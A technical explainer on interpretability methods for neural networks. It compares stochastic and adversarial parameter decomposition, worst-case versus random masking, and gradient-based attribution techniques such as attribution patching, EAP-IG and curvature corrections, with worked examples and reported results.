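APD already found almost the right directions, but its parts were 6% to 11% too short. Both papers suggest that this shrinkage came from APD's penalty on the size of its parts, which was meant to keep them simple. SPD penalizes only the importance values, so its improvement on this is little evidence about how random masks compare with gradients.

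Bushnaq and colleagues got stronger evidence from a harder version of the model, in which they inserted an identity matrix (which passes its input on unchanged) between compression and reconstruction. In the small model, SPD found five pieces for the columns of W and two that add up to the identity matrix, as expected, while the spare pieces shrank to almost nothing. APD failed on this model. SPD also needed less tuning, but it differs from APD in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from replacing gradients.

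Another model has to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. SPD split the neurons' input matrix into 100 pieces, each important for one input. It split their output matrix into 50 pieces that were active together on all inputs, which Bushnaq and colleagues treated as a single mechanism. APD had split the output matrix into about 100 parts, one for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues had not known beforehand which answer was right. They prefer SPD's because it reconstructs the computation more cleanly and agrees better with their theory, and they attribute APD's answer to a poor choice of how many parts to keep.

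The answer also depended on the strength of the penalty. When it was too weak, several pieces became important for the same input. When it was too strong, the importance values fell well below 1 and the outgoing matrix split into roughly one piece per input, much as in APD. The original implementation allowed masks to go below 0, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that this splitting largely disappears when they can't.

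SPD gave similar results when Bushnaq and colleagues spread the neurons over two or three layers. APD had not worked well with more than two layers. But SPD's outcome depended on the random starting values. In the two-layer model, the pieces also had slightly larger effects than the original weights, and the researchers did not understand why.

### The dispute over the outgoing matrix

In a discussion of the SPD paper on the forum LessWrong, commenters disagreed mainly about the outgoing matrix. One argued that SPD reveals nothing interesting because its pieces must add up to the original weights, which forces it to return either an obvious set of directions or the whole matrix. The incoming matrix reads 100 inputs from a 1,000-dimensional space, where they are easy to separate. The outgoing matrix has to carry information about all 100 inputs from only 50 neurons, and SPD left it whole.

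One SPD author replied that SPD keeps a matrix whole only if the network uses it as a single linear operation. When a nonlinearity follows, as it does after the incoming matrix, SPD can usually separate the computations. The author also thought that real networks would mostly use their outgoing matrices as single linear operations, because reading out each result separately would add a lot of noise. The commenter expected trained models to arrange such interference so that it helps them, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

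The commenter also expected mechanisms that share weights to add up to more than the original weights. The author answered that in the group's theory of such networks, the circuits' weights do add up to the whole network's weights. Another objection was that SPD could not find more pieces than the larger dimension of a matrix. The author was confident that it could, but conceded that no toy model in the paper showed this directly, and cited only a preliminary result from a tiny language model.

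The author agreed with the criticism of the toy model used as a test. Later analysis had suggested that the model does not really perform many separate computations on shared neurons, which made it a weaker test than the authors had hoped. The reply about nonlinearities explains why SPD can split some matrices and not others. But the toy model cannot show whether SPD was correct to leave the outgoing matrix whole, because nobody had independent knowledge of the right answer.

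### Extension to small transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025) adapted SPD to transformers. The original predictors cannot account for the fact that the same word may matter more in one position than in another. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", for example, the second "bank" is probably more important for what follows. Christensen and Smith therefore added a small attention network to the predictors so that they can use the surrounding tokens.

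They first decomposed a two-layer model with one attention head per layer. A special token appears twice in each sequence, the second time at the end, and the model has to repeat the token that followed it the first time. This requires two steps. The first layer marks the token to be copied as the one after the special token, and the second layer lets the final position find and copy it.

SPD recovered this circuit. Five of the six matrices that compute the heads' queries, keys and values needed only one piece each, mostly active at the expected positions. The sixth, which carries the copied token's identity, needed 11 pieces, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith think it needs more because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The decomposed model's output was almost identical to the original's, even though its attention pattern matched less well in the first layer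 (a divergence of 0.385) than in the second (0.002).

The GPT-2 small experiment used only two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. There were 96 active pieces. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions of one athlete's pieces in the original model made that athlete's sport much less likely and had little effect on the prediction for the other athlete. Because this test changed the original model, it is stronger evidence than a good reconstruction.

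A decomposition fitted to two sentences leaves most of the weights unused, and training can write new computations into them. To discourage this, Christensen and Smith also masked random subsets of layers, so that no piece could depend on the others being masked in a particular way. But they trained partly on runs with each mask fixed at g, which helped training converge. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* later warned against treating a close output match on such runs as evidence of a good decomposition, because a method trained on fixed masks can reproduce the output almost perfectly without computing it the way the original model does.

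Even the count of 96 pieces can be misleading. If a head has no active query or key pieces, its attention scores all become zero. It then attends equally to every token, which can still affect the output.

Christensen and Smith keep SPD's definition of importance but caution that ablations are "not truly causal", because an ablation's effects depend on interactions within the model. They acknowledge that most of their evidence for the decompositions comes from ablations, and that the true mechanisms are hard to establish by other means, even in small transformers.

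## Random masks compared with worst-case masks

SPD's definition of importance requires the output to stay the same under every permitted mask, but SPD checks only random draws. Let r stand for the random numbers that set the masks, and D(r) for the divergence between the original output and the masked one. Training on random masks lowers the average of D(r), whereas the definition concerns its largest value:

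random-mask loss = E[D(r)]

worst-case loss = max D(r), over every r between 0 and 1.

D is never negative and changes continuously with r, so if its average were exactly zero, it would be zero for every mask. But real training always leaves some error, and then the average can be small even if a few masks ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues report this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. When they trained only on random masks, a search could still find permitted masks with "worse-than-random" error.

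### Random masks rarely remove almost everything

A piece is idle on an input if its importance there is 0. Its random mask is uniform between 0 and 1, so the average of n such masks is close to one half, with a standard deviation of 1/√(12n). In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, about 9,800 of the pieces in use are idle at a typical token position, so the standard deviation is 0.003. The chance that the average falls below 0.45 is less than one in 10²¹. Random masks therefore test the model with its idle pieces at about half strength on average, and practically never with nearly all of them removed.

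Widespread redundancy can pass such a test. Suppose 1,000 components supply the same signal and any 100 of them are enough:

y = min(1, (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₀₀₀)/100).

If every component has importance 0, the random masks add up to about 500, give or take 9, so y is 1 on any draw we could expect to see. Removing all the components makes y 0. We would conclude from the random test that none of them matters, even though the output depends on them entirely.

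The average mask varies more in small groups of pieces. One matrix in the model's second layer has only 15 pieces in use, so if all were idle, their average mask would have a standard deviation of 0.07. But the chance that all 15 masks fall below 0.1 would still be 10⁻¹⁵.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained two decompositions that differed only in whether training included worst-case masks. Including these masks improved the model's predictions most when r was small, where masks remove nearly everything they are allowed to.

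### Harmful combinations are rare

Random masks can also miss combinations that remove only some of the idle components. But they easily detect a single cancelling pair, such as y = 1 + a − b, where removing both components leaves the output unchanged but removing only one does not. If both wrongly have importance 0, the error is the difference between their masks. Its mean square is 1/6 under random masks, compared with 1 in the worst case.

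Many small cancelling pairs are much harder to detect with random masks. Suppose 100 idle terms feed into the output, half equal to +0.1 and half to −0.1, so they sum to 0. Independent random masks shift the sum by about 0.29 (one standard deviation), but removing every term of one sign shifts it by 5. The chance that random masks shift it by 4 or more is less than one in 10¹³.

| Idle terms | Typical shift under random masks | Largest possible shift |
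|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 500 |

The typical shift grows with the square root of the number of terms, while the largest shift grows linearly, so random masks become a weaker check as the decomposition gets larger. This may be why the problem was not obvious in SPD's toy models.

### Searching for the worst mask

Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition in 2026. They abbreviate it to VPD, because APD already stood for the attribution-based method. VPD keeps SPD's rank-one pieces and its rule for masks, but it also chooses some values of r by optimisation:

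1. Run the model with the current masks and measure the divergence from the original output.
2. Calculate how the divergence would change if each r changed slightly.
3. Move every r in the direction that increases the divergence, and reset any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

The search cannot weaken a piece with importance 1.

VPD keeps its values of r from one batch of texts to the next and updates them three times per training step, because starting a long search at every step would be too slow. The search might then get stuck in a poor local maximum during training, so Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the finished decomposition with a fresh, longer search on each batch. They also keep the random-mask loss, with equal weight, to stop training from stalling early on or neglecting the average case.

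During evaluation, the search must use the same r for every text in the batch, so that it finds systematic flaws and mostly ignores noise. Suppose the 100 small terms come from circuits that are irrelevant to the current input, and a different random half of them is positive on each input. A search on one input can still shift the sum by 5. Because no shared mask suits every input, the most damaging one over many inputs removes 50 terms, no matter which, and shifts the sum by only about 0.5 (root mean square). If the same terms are positive on every input, a shared mask can still shift the sum by 5 each time.

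### The lookup-table argument

Bushnaq and colleagues require idle parts to be removable in any combination, partly to rule out lookup-table decompositions, which have a separate part for each training input. These decompositions also need a remainder, a part that isn't important on any input but makes all the parts sum to the original weights.

A small example is the network y = x₁ + x₂, which has weights (1, 1). It outputs 3 for both training inputs, (2, 1) and (1, 2).

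| Part | Weights | Important on |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Second | (3, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Remainder | (−2, −2) | Neither input |

The weights add up to (1, 1), and each input gets the right answer from its own part. But the first part ignores x₁. On the new input (1, 1), it gives 3, while the network gives 2.

Now let p and q be the masks of the second part and the remainder. On the input (2, 1), the output is

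3 + 6p − 6q.

This is correct when both are off or both are on. When only the second part is on, the output is 9.

The same requirement makes it possible to merge explanations of different inputs. If S₁ contains the parts important on input x₁, and S₂ those important on x₂, then

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂), and likewise for x₂.

Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build up from single inputs to narrow behaviours, such as closing brackets, and eventually to the whole model. They are unsure whether their current decomposition is robust enough for this.

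The argument supports testing many combinations, but it doesn't show that the test needs worst-case masks. In the small example, random masks give an average squared error of 6, which is enough to reject the table. Bushnaq and colleagues also varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, and VPD always used about 6,500 to 7,000 instead of filling the extra space with ever narrower pieces. But they saw the same pattern with SPD, which uses only random masks, so this experiment doesn't show a need for worst-case masks either. The case for worst-case masks rests on errors that are spread thinly over many pieces.

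### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and decomposed its 24 non-embedding weight matrices. Of the 38,912 available pieces, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was more than negligible. At any one position, an average of 205 of the live pieces, or 2.1%, had an importance above 0.

The next table gives the model's loss on new text. The last column shows how far into its training the original model reached the same loss.

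| Masks | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces intact | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Pieces with importance 0 removed, all others intact | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each mask equal to the piece's importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |

Removing every idle piece raises the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.13 for random masks. This difference is expected if random masks leave the idle pieces at about half strength. As the last column shows, a small increase in loss can correspond to a large share of what the model learned in training.

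The worst-case search does far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it for different numbers of steps on 128 texts of 512 tokens.

| Search steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues report a divergence of about 67.2 when they set all the weight matrices to zero. A model that gave each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. At 160 steps, the masked model is already worse than this uniform model, even though the search has weakened only what the importance values allow. Random masks gave a divergence of 0.24.

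These figures are lower bounds. Finding a harmful mask proves that one exists, but a failed search may have stopped too early. The divergence was still rising at 320 steps, so the true worst case could be higher than 40.2.

### Six pieces or 150

The choice of masks also changes how large a circuit appears. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues froze the pieces and learned new importance values for this one prediction, keeping as few pieces as possible. They did this once with each mask fixed at its piece's importance value, and once with a mixture of random and worst-case masks. The last three columns give the probability of "her" under each kind of mask.

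| Masks used to find the circuit | Pieces kept | Fixed masks | Random masks | Worst-case masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and worst-case | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form a plausible explanation. Four carry the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost", and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. They are nearly the same as the strongest paths in the larger circuit. With fixed masks, they also produce "her" after "The lady lost". Tests with random masks do not reveal that anything is missing, and a search that used only random masks found a 14-piece circuit that failed the worst-case test just as badly. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six pieces are enough to produce the answer but do not suppress other pathways that would produce different words.

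They also count it against small circuits that these often give the right word a higher probability than the model does. This is weak evidence, because the 150-piece circuit does the same, giving "her" a probability of 1.000 against the model's 0.586. Both searches rewarded a high probability for "her", not a match to the model's probabilities.

The worst-case test is also less reliable here than on a batch. With only one prompt, the search can't share masks across inputs, so it may fit them to noise. Bushnaq and colleagues try to prevent this by restricting the search to pieces that were important somewhere in the original prompt and masking the rest at random. The search can still combine many pieces, and some of the 150 may be in the circuit only because they block rare combinations.

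A second example gives firmer support because it includes an ablation of the original model. After "< u , v", the original model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Removing the output pieces of the second layer's attention at the last position lowers this to 0.015, so the prediction depends on them. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed those pieces from a 158-piece circuit, the probability stayed at about 1.000 under fixed masks but fell to 0.021 under worst-case masks. Only the worst-case test showed the dependence found in the original model.

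Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by masking. Their examples make this plausible but come from one small model. Some earlier work did search for damaging combinations. In their test of completeness, Wang and colleagues looked for the worst heads to remove from the IOI circuit, whereas VPD's search weakens pieces outside it.

### How much robustness to demand

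Bushnaq and colleagues do not want a decomposition to survive every possible mask. In theory, a network can hold more circuits than it has neurons, with only a few in use on any input. The others add small amounts of interference, which mostly cancel out. An unrestricted search for masks could keep all the positive interference and remove all the negative, changing the output through circuits that the network is hardly using.

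Complete robustness would require treating most of the 100 small terms as important. Suppose we tolerate a shift of 1. If the search can remove any combination of idle terms, at most ten of each sign can be idle, so the other 80 must have importance 1. Each of them changes the output by only 0.1, and since terms of the same sign are interchangeable, nothing in the network determines which ones should count. If the signs vary between inputs and the inputs share a mask, the typical shift is at most about 0.5, so all 100 can be idle.

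Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest basing the answer on the intended use, including which combinations of pieces someone might realistically remove and on which inputs the result matters. For example, an engineer might remove the pieces that matter only for biology. That mask is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text, and if it did, the damage would be limited to a few texts. A systematic flaw, however, could change the model's behaviour on many texts that have nothing to do with biology.

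This is reasonable if people choose the pieces by what they appear to do. It is less reassuring if an engineer tunes the masks by gradient descent to get a certain behaviour, because that procedure resembles the worst-case search and could unintentionally find the same fragile combinations.

Merging explanations requires only that a model explaining one input still works when the pieces important on other inputs are switched on, which is a weaker condition than complete robustness. Researchers could test those combinations directly. For future work, Bushnaq and colleagues propose a similar search that concentrates on the pieces important on other inputs in the same batch. They also think much greater robustness is still achievable.

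### What "unimportant" means

If a longer search can always do more damage, an importance of 0 cannot simply mean that a piece is irrelevant to the output. In the example with 100 terms, suppose all of them are idle and the tolerance is 1. A search that stops after removing ten positive terms finds nothing wrong, but a search that removes an eleventh rejects the decomposition, even though the network is the same.

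A claim that pieces are unimportant should therefore state which masks are permitted, which inputs share them, how long the search ran and how much change in output is acceptable. For the 67-million-parameter model, with masks shared across 128 texts, a 20-step search found no combination of permitted ablations with a divergence above 0.83. A 320-step search reached 40.2, which hardly supports calling the pieces unimportant. The claim also applies to the idle pieces as a set. A harmful combination shows that they matter jointly, but not which of them deserves a higher value.

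Importance also depends on what counts as one piece. In the cancelling pair, a and b are both important if each has its own mask, but a shared mask never changes the output, so as a group they have importance 0. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that VPD's masks may be stricter than necessary because it groups related pieces only after training.

The mask tests also don't lead to a unique set of pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random starting values and compared each piece with its closest match in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28, far above the 0.01 for untrained pieces but far below 1. They suggest that many decompositions may be equally faithful. An importance value therefore applies only to a piece in a particular decomposition, and another run may contain no equivalent piece.

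An outside commenter on the paper also objected that VPD looks for pieces that matter on few tokens, while the circuits most worth understanding, such as those behind deception, might be active on many. One author replied that VPD does find pieces used on nearly every token, including a pair that directs attention to the previous one, but conceded that it would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if all of them were always in use. Worst-case masks can't test whether VPD has divided such pieces correctly, however long the search runs, because a piece with importance 1 on every input is never masked.

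## Gradient attribution

The search for worst-case masks uses gradients to decide which way to move each mask. Researchers also use gradients directly as importance scores, mainly because they take little compute. Replacing components one at a time requires a separate run of the network for each. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neurons to test on a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate component. A gradient method scores them all at once, but it assumes that the output changes in proportion to the change in each component.

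### A first-order estimate of a replacement

Let Y(a) be the output as a function of one component's activation a, with the input held fixed and later layers free to respond. Replacing a with a′, the component's value on another input, changes the output by

Δ = Y(a′) − Y(a).

A first-order Taylor expansion around a gives

Δ ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇Y(a),

where ∇Y(a) is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. This estimate is called attribution patching. One forward pass on the original input supplies a for every component, a forward pass on the other input supplies every a′, and a single backward pass supplies all the gradients.

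When a′ is zero, attribution patching estimates that removing the component lowers the output by a · ∇Y(a). This is also the slope f′(1) of the response curve f(m) = Y(ma), where m is a mask that multiplies the component and m = 1 leaves it at full strength. The estimate therefore extends the curve's tangent at m = 1 to m = 0.

The estimate is exact if the curve is straight. In the earlier network with a true backup, y = a + b′, the slope at full strength is 1, so the predicted fall in output is 1. Deleting a lowers the output by only 0.5, because b′ switches on once a drops below half strength.

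The next table gives the scores of a and b in the test networks with a zero baseline. The scores in the last column use the gradient at the baseline end of the path, where both components are zero.

| Network | Score at full strength | Fall with everything removed | Score at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole route | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant pair | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Joint requirement | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |
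| Cancelling pair | +1 and −1 | 0 | +1 and −1 |
| Counterweight (a only) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In all five networks, the output changes linearly when one component is scaled at a time. Each component's gradient score at full strength therefore equals the drop in output from removing that component alone. Like single ablation, gradient attribution misses the redundant pair and counts the joint requirement's output twice.

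A gradient approximates the effect of noising when taken in the intact run and of denoising when taken in the corrupted run. Using both gradients distinguishes a redundant pair of components from a pair in which both are required, as using both kinds of patching does.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed averaging the gradient along a whole path in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). For a function F of several quantities, an input x and a baseline x′, the integrated gradient of quantity i is

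IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

These scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. It follows from the chain rule. As α goes from 0 to 1, F changes at the rate

dF/dα = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F/∂xᵢ.

Integrating the left side gives the total change in F, and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores.

With a zero baseline, both components of a test network equal α along the path. In the redundant pair, the slope with respect to a is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so a's score, the average slope, is 0.5. In the joint requirement, the slope with respect to a equals b, which is α, so the average is also 0.5. Integrated gradients therefore give each component 0.5 in both networks, as Shapley values do, and cannot distinguish the two networks.

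Completeness alone does not determine how to divide the output. In the joint requirement, a path that restores a first and then b assigns 0 to a and 1 to b, which also add up to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that earlier work had found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique. They show that it is the only method that satisfies completeness and three further conditions, one of which is that a variable the function ignores must score 0.

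The result also depends on which values change along the path. If only a changes and everything else keeps its intact value, the integral is exactly Y(a) − Y(0), the effect of removing a alone. Each component of the redundant pair then scores 0 again, and each component of the joint requirement scores 1. Researchers use the same name for both versions.

### Saturated attention

Two problems make attribution patching miss important components in transformers. One comes from the softmax function, which turns a head's attention scores into weights that add up to 1. The head computes these scores by comparing the current token's query vector with the key vector of each token it can attend to. If one token's score is far above the rest, its weight is already close to 1, and a small change in the score barely changes the weight.

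When only one key changes, its weight is a sigmoid function of its score, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose a replacement moves s from 6 to −6. The weight then falls from 0.998 to 0.002. The slope at s = 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a fall of 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03, about 3% of the real one. The gradient can also overestimate the fall. If s moves from 0 to −6, the slope at the start is 0.25 and the predicted fall is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, although the weight starts at only 0.5.

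Kramár and colleagues found this failure in Pythia-12B on a prompt about Barcelona. Many of the components that were ranked far too low by the gradient were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights substantially. They correct this by recomputing the softmax exactly with the new query or key and using the gradient only for the computation after it. In the example, this gives the exact change in the weight, −0.995, instead of the estimate of −0.03. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

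Attention gradients can also vanish without saturation, when a head splits its attention between two positions that carry the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* introduces GIM, a method that counters this by changing how gradients pass back through the softmax.

### Cancelling effects

Gradient attribution can also fail when a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the total is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001, a hundredth of the true value. This minor error in one part removes the component from the ranking. Such cancellation is likely because later layers compensate for changes in earlier ones.

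Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop. For each layer in turn, they block the gradient from passing through that layer's output, which is equivalent to holding the output at its intact value. They then average the absolute values of the resulting scores, with a small correction for the number of layers. If a single layer carries the indirect effect in the example, blocking it gives a score of 1. With ten layers, the average would be about 0.11, which is enough to notice the component. But the average no longer estimates the total effect, since it would be about half as large with twenty layers.

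The evidence that cancellation caused the errors is mixed. Among the three neurons that GradDrop rescued most clearly, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect. Cancellation between two indirect routes might explain its error, but the ratio of direct to total effect can't show this.

Attribution patching with both corrections is called AtP*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest real effects and verify them by patching. Plain attribution patching beat the alternatives they tried, such as patching components in blocks, and AtP* found important components that the plain version missed. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation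 tends to be specific to a prompt. They compared only rankings, so the results do not show how close the estimated effects are to the real ones.

### Scoring connections

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to the connections between components. For a connection from u to v, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL,

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted inputs, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. Five blends were enough, so it takes about five times as long as EAP.

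They built circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small from the highest-scoring connections and measured how much of the model's behaviour each circuit preserved. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 connections, because EAP scored the essential connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer too low. EAP-IG avoided this problem. On the IOI task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

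EAP-IG's scores correlated with real patching effects at above 0.8 on every task, always more strongly than EAP's. But its average error was not consistently smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all connections agreed less well with patching. EAP-IG was generally better only at identifying the top 50 or so connections.

One possible reason EAP-IG finds better circuits without estimating patching effects much better is that it changes the whole input along its path. Redundant components therefore move together, and EAP-IG can give each of them credit, as in the redundant pair. Hanna and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that averaging the gradients at the clean and corrupted ends worked as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. This two-point average also gives 0.5 to each component in both the redundant pair and the joint requirement.

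A circuit can contain most of the components of a known circuit and still be unfaithful. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the manually found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%.

Researchers have responded differently to such results. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a study of how models express confidence, uses EAP-IG as a compromise because it takes less computation than patching and is more reliable than plain gradients. *Failure by Interference* (2025) reports that EAP and similar approximations did not give reasonably faithful circuits for balancing parentheses, so it used real patching.

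### Correcting for curvature

The first term that attribution patching leaves out is a measure of curvature. With δ = a′ − a, the error is

Δ − δ · ∇Y(a) = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute δᵀHδ with one additional backward pass and add half of it to the estimate. For large replacements they divide the path into several steps and correct each one.

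They found that most of this curvature comes from the layers after a component, not from the component's own activation function. The two quantities differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. This does not contradict Kramár and colleagues' correction for attention, which applies to queries and keys that feed directly into a softmax.

The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The integrated gradients calculation here changes one head at a time.

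| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |
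| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too costly |

The correction works well on the IOI task in two of the three models and hardly at all on factual recall. Where it fails, curvature may not explain all of the error. When only one head changes, integrated gradients should converge on the exact patching effect as the number of steps increases. But on Pythia-410M, the error rose from 17.3% with ten steps to 18.8% with about forty. Either the response changes too sharply for even forty steps to capture, or part of the measured error has another source.

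Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term to flag unreliable scores. They divide its size by the size of the original estimate and treat a ratio above 0.3 as a warning. In Pythia-410M, this flagged 40% of components and caught 89% of those with a relative error above 50%, but only about a third of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2, head 4.11, one of the previous token heads in the IOI circuit, ranks 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. Its ratio was 1.32, above the warning threshold, and the correction raised it to 12th.

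Another approach is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors to correct the other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (October 2026) reported that many components' errors on a prompt share the same sign, and that a component tends to have a similar error on other prompts of the same task. Averaging over more prompts therefore does not remove the errors. In Gemma-2-9B, they measured 256 neurons per layer, including a representative sample, and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. This lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. For average effects on factual completion, corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error. The single-prompt method also reduced error in a model with 32 billion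 parameters.

Relevance patching keeps the activation difference but changes the rules for the backward pass. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, it computes gradients through a replacement model with identical forward values. *RelP* (2025) reports that its scores match real patching better than attribution patching does, particularly for MLP outputs and the residual stream. A single replacement there changes a lot at once, so a linear approximation is least likely to be accurate.

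### What the benchmarks measure

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark for circuit-finding methods that covers four tasks and five models. Attribution and mask-optimisation methods performed best. The benchmark scores circuits of different sizes by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour, not by how accurately a method estimates each component's effect.

GIM was designed for the first goal. When Zhang and Wang tested it on the second, its scores for individual components were significantly worse than those from plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. A method's rank on a circuit benchmark therefore doesn't show whether its score for a particular head is accurate. The methods also disagree with each other, and *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) traces most of the disagreement on this benchmark to the MLP layers.

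*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a method that does not estimate the effect of replacing an activation and needs no corrupted prompts. It collects gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights over many paraphrases, finds the directions these gradients share, and scores each component by how much it contributes to them. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the method matched or beat EAP and its variants. Its ten highest-ranked heads for IOI in GPT-2 small all belonged to the known circuit. But because the method uses no replacement value, its scores do not correspond to the effect of any particular ablation.

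### How stable the scores are

A component's score also varies with the prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 small by patching them directly. Across prompts for the same task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean, so some of the variation comes from the network itself. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

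Méloux and colleagues then drew repeated samples from the same data and ran EAP-IG on each. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either. It averaged 0.56 over three tasks and three models. They suggest reporting this figure for at least 100 resamples, and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

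The choice of settings mattered even more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the overlap between one variant's circuit for the greater-than task and the most typical circuit was only 0.086. But some of the circuits compared were very poor. The IOI circuits in the same model had at most 12 connections, and their outputs differed from the full model's on 69% to 82% of inputs. Their instability is a good reason to distrust the procedure that found them, but weak evidence that faithful circuits are equally unstable.

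Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced part of the variation to a flaw in EAP-IG. The method gives every step along the path equal weight, although a component's activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step:

EAP-IG: (a_K − a₀)/K · Σ ∂Y/∂a(k)

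CEAP: Σ ∂Y/∂a(k) · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Here K is the number of steps, a_k is the activation at step k, and ∂Y/∂a(k) is the gradient there.

Equal weights can reverse a ranking. For example, let y = a² + 0.8b, and suppose that a = α² and b = α as the input moves from α = 0 to α = 1. Then a contributes 1 to the final output and b contributes 0.8. With many small steps, EAP-IG assigns ⅔ to a and 0.8 to b, while CEAP assigns 1 to a and 0.8 to b. In the experiments, CEAP's circuits overlapped across resamples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

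Even with better scoring, circuits still depended on the wording of the prompt. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each sentence in the subject–verb agreement task, the circuits in GPT-2 small formed two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that perhaps no finite set of prompts can reveal a complete circuit for a task. Méloux and colleagues had found that paraphrasing changed circuits less than resampling did, with an average overlap of 0.80, but they did not test paraphrases on this task.

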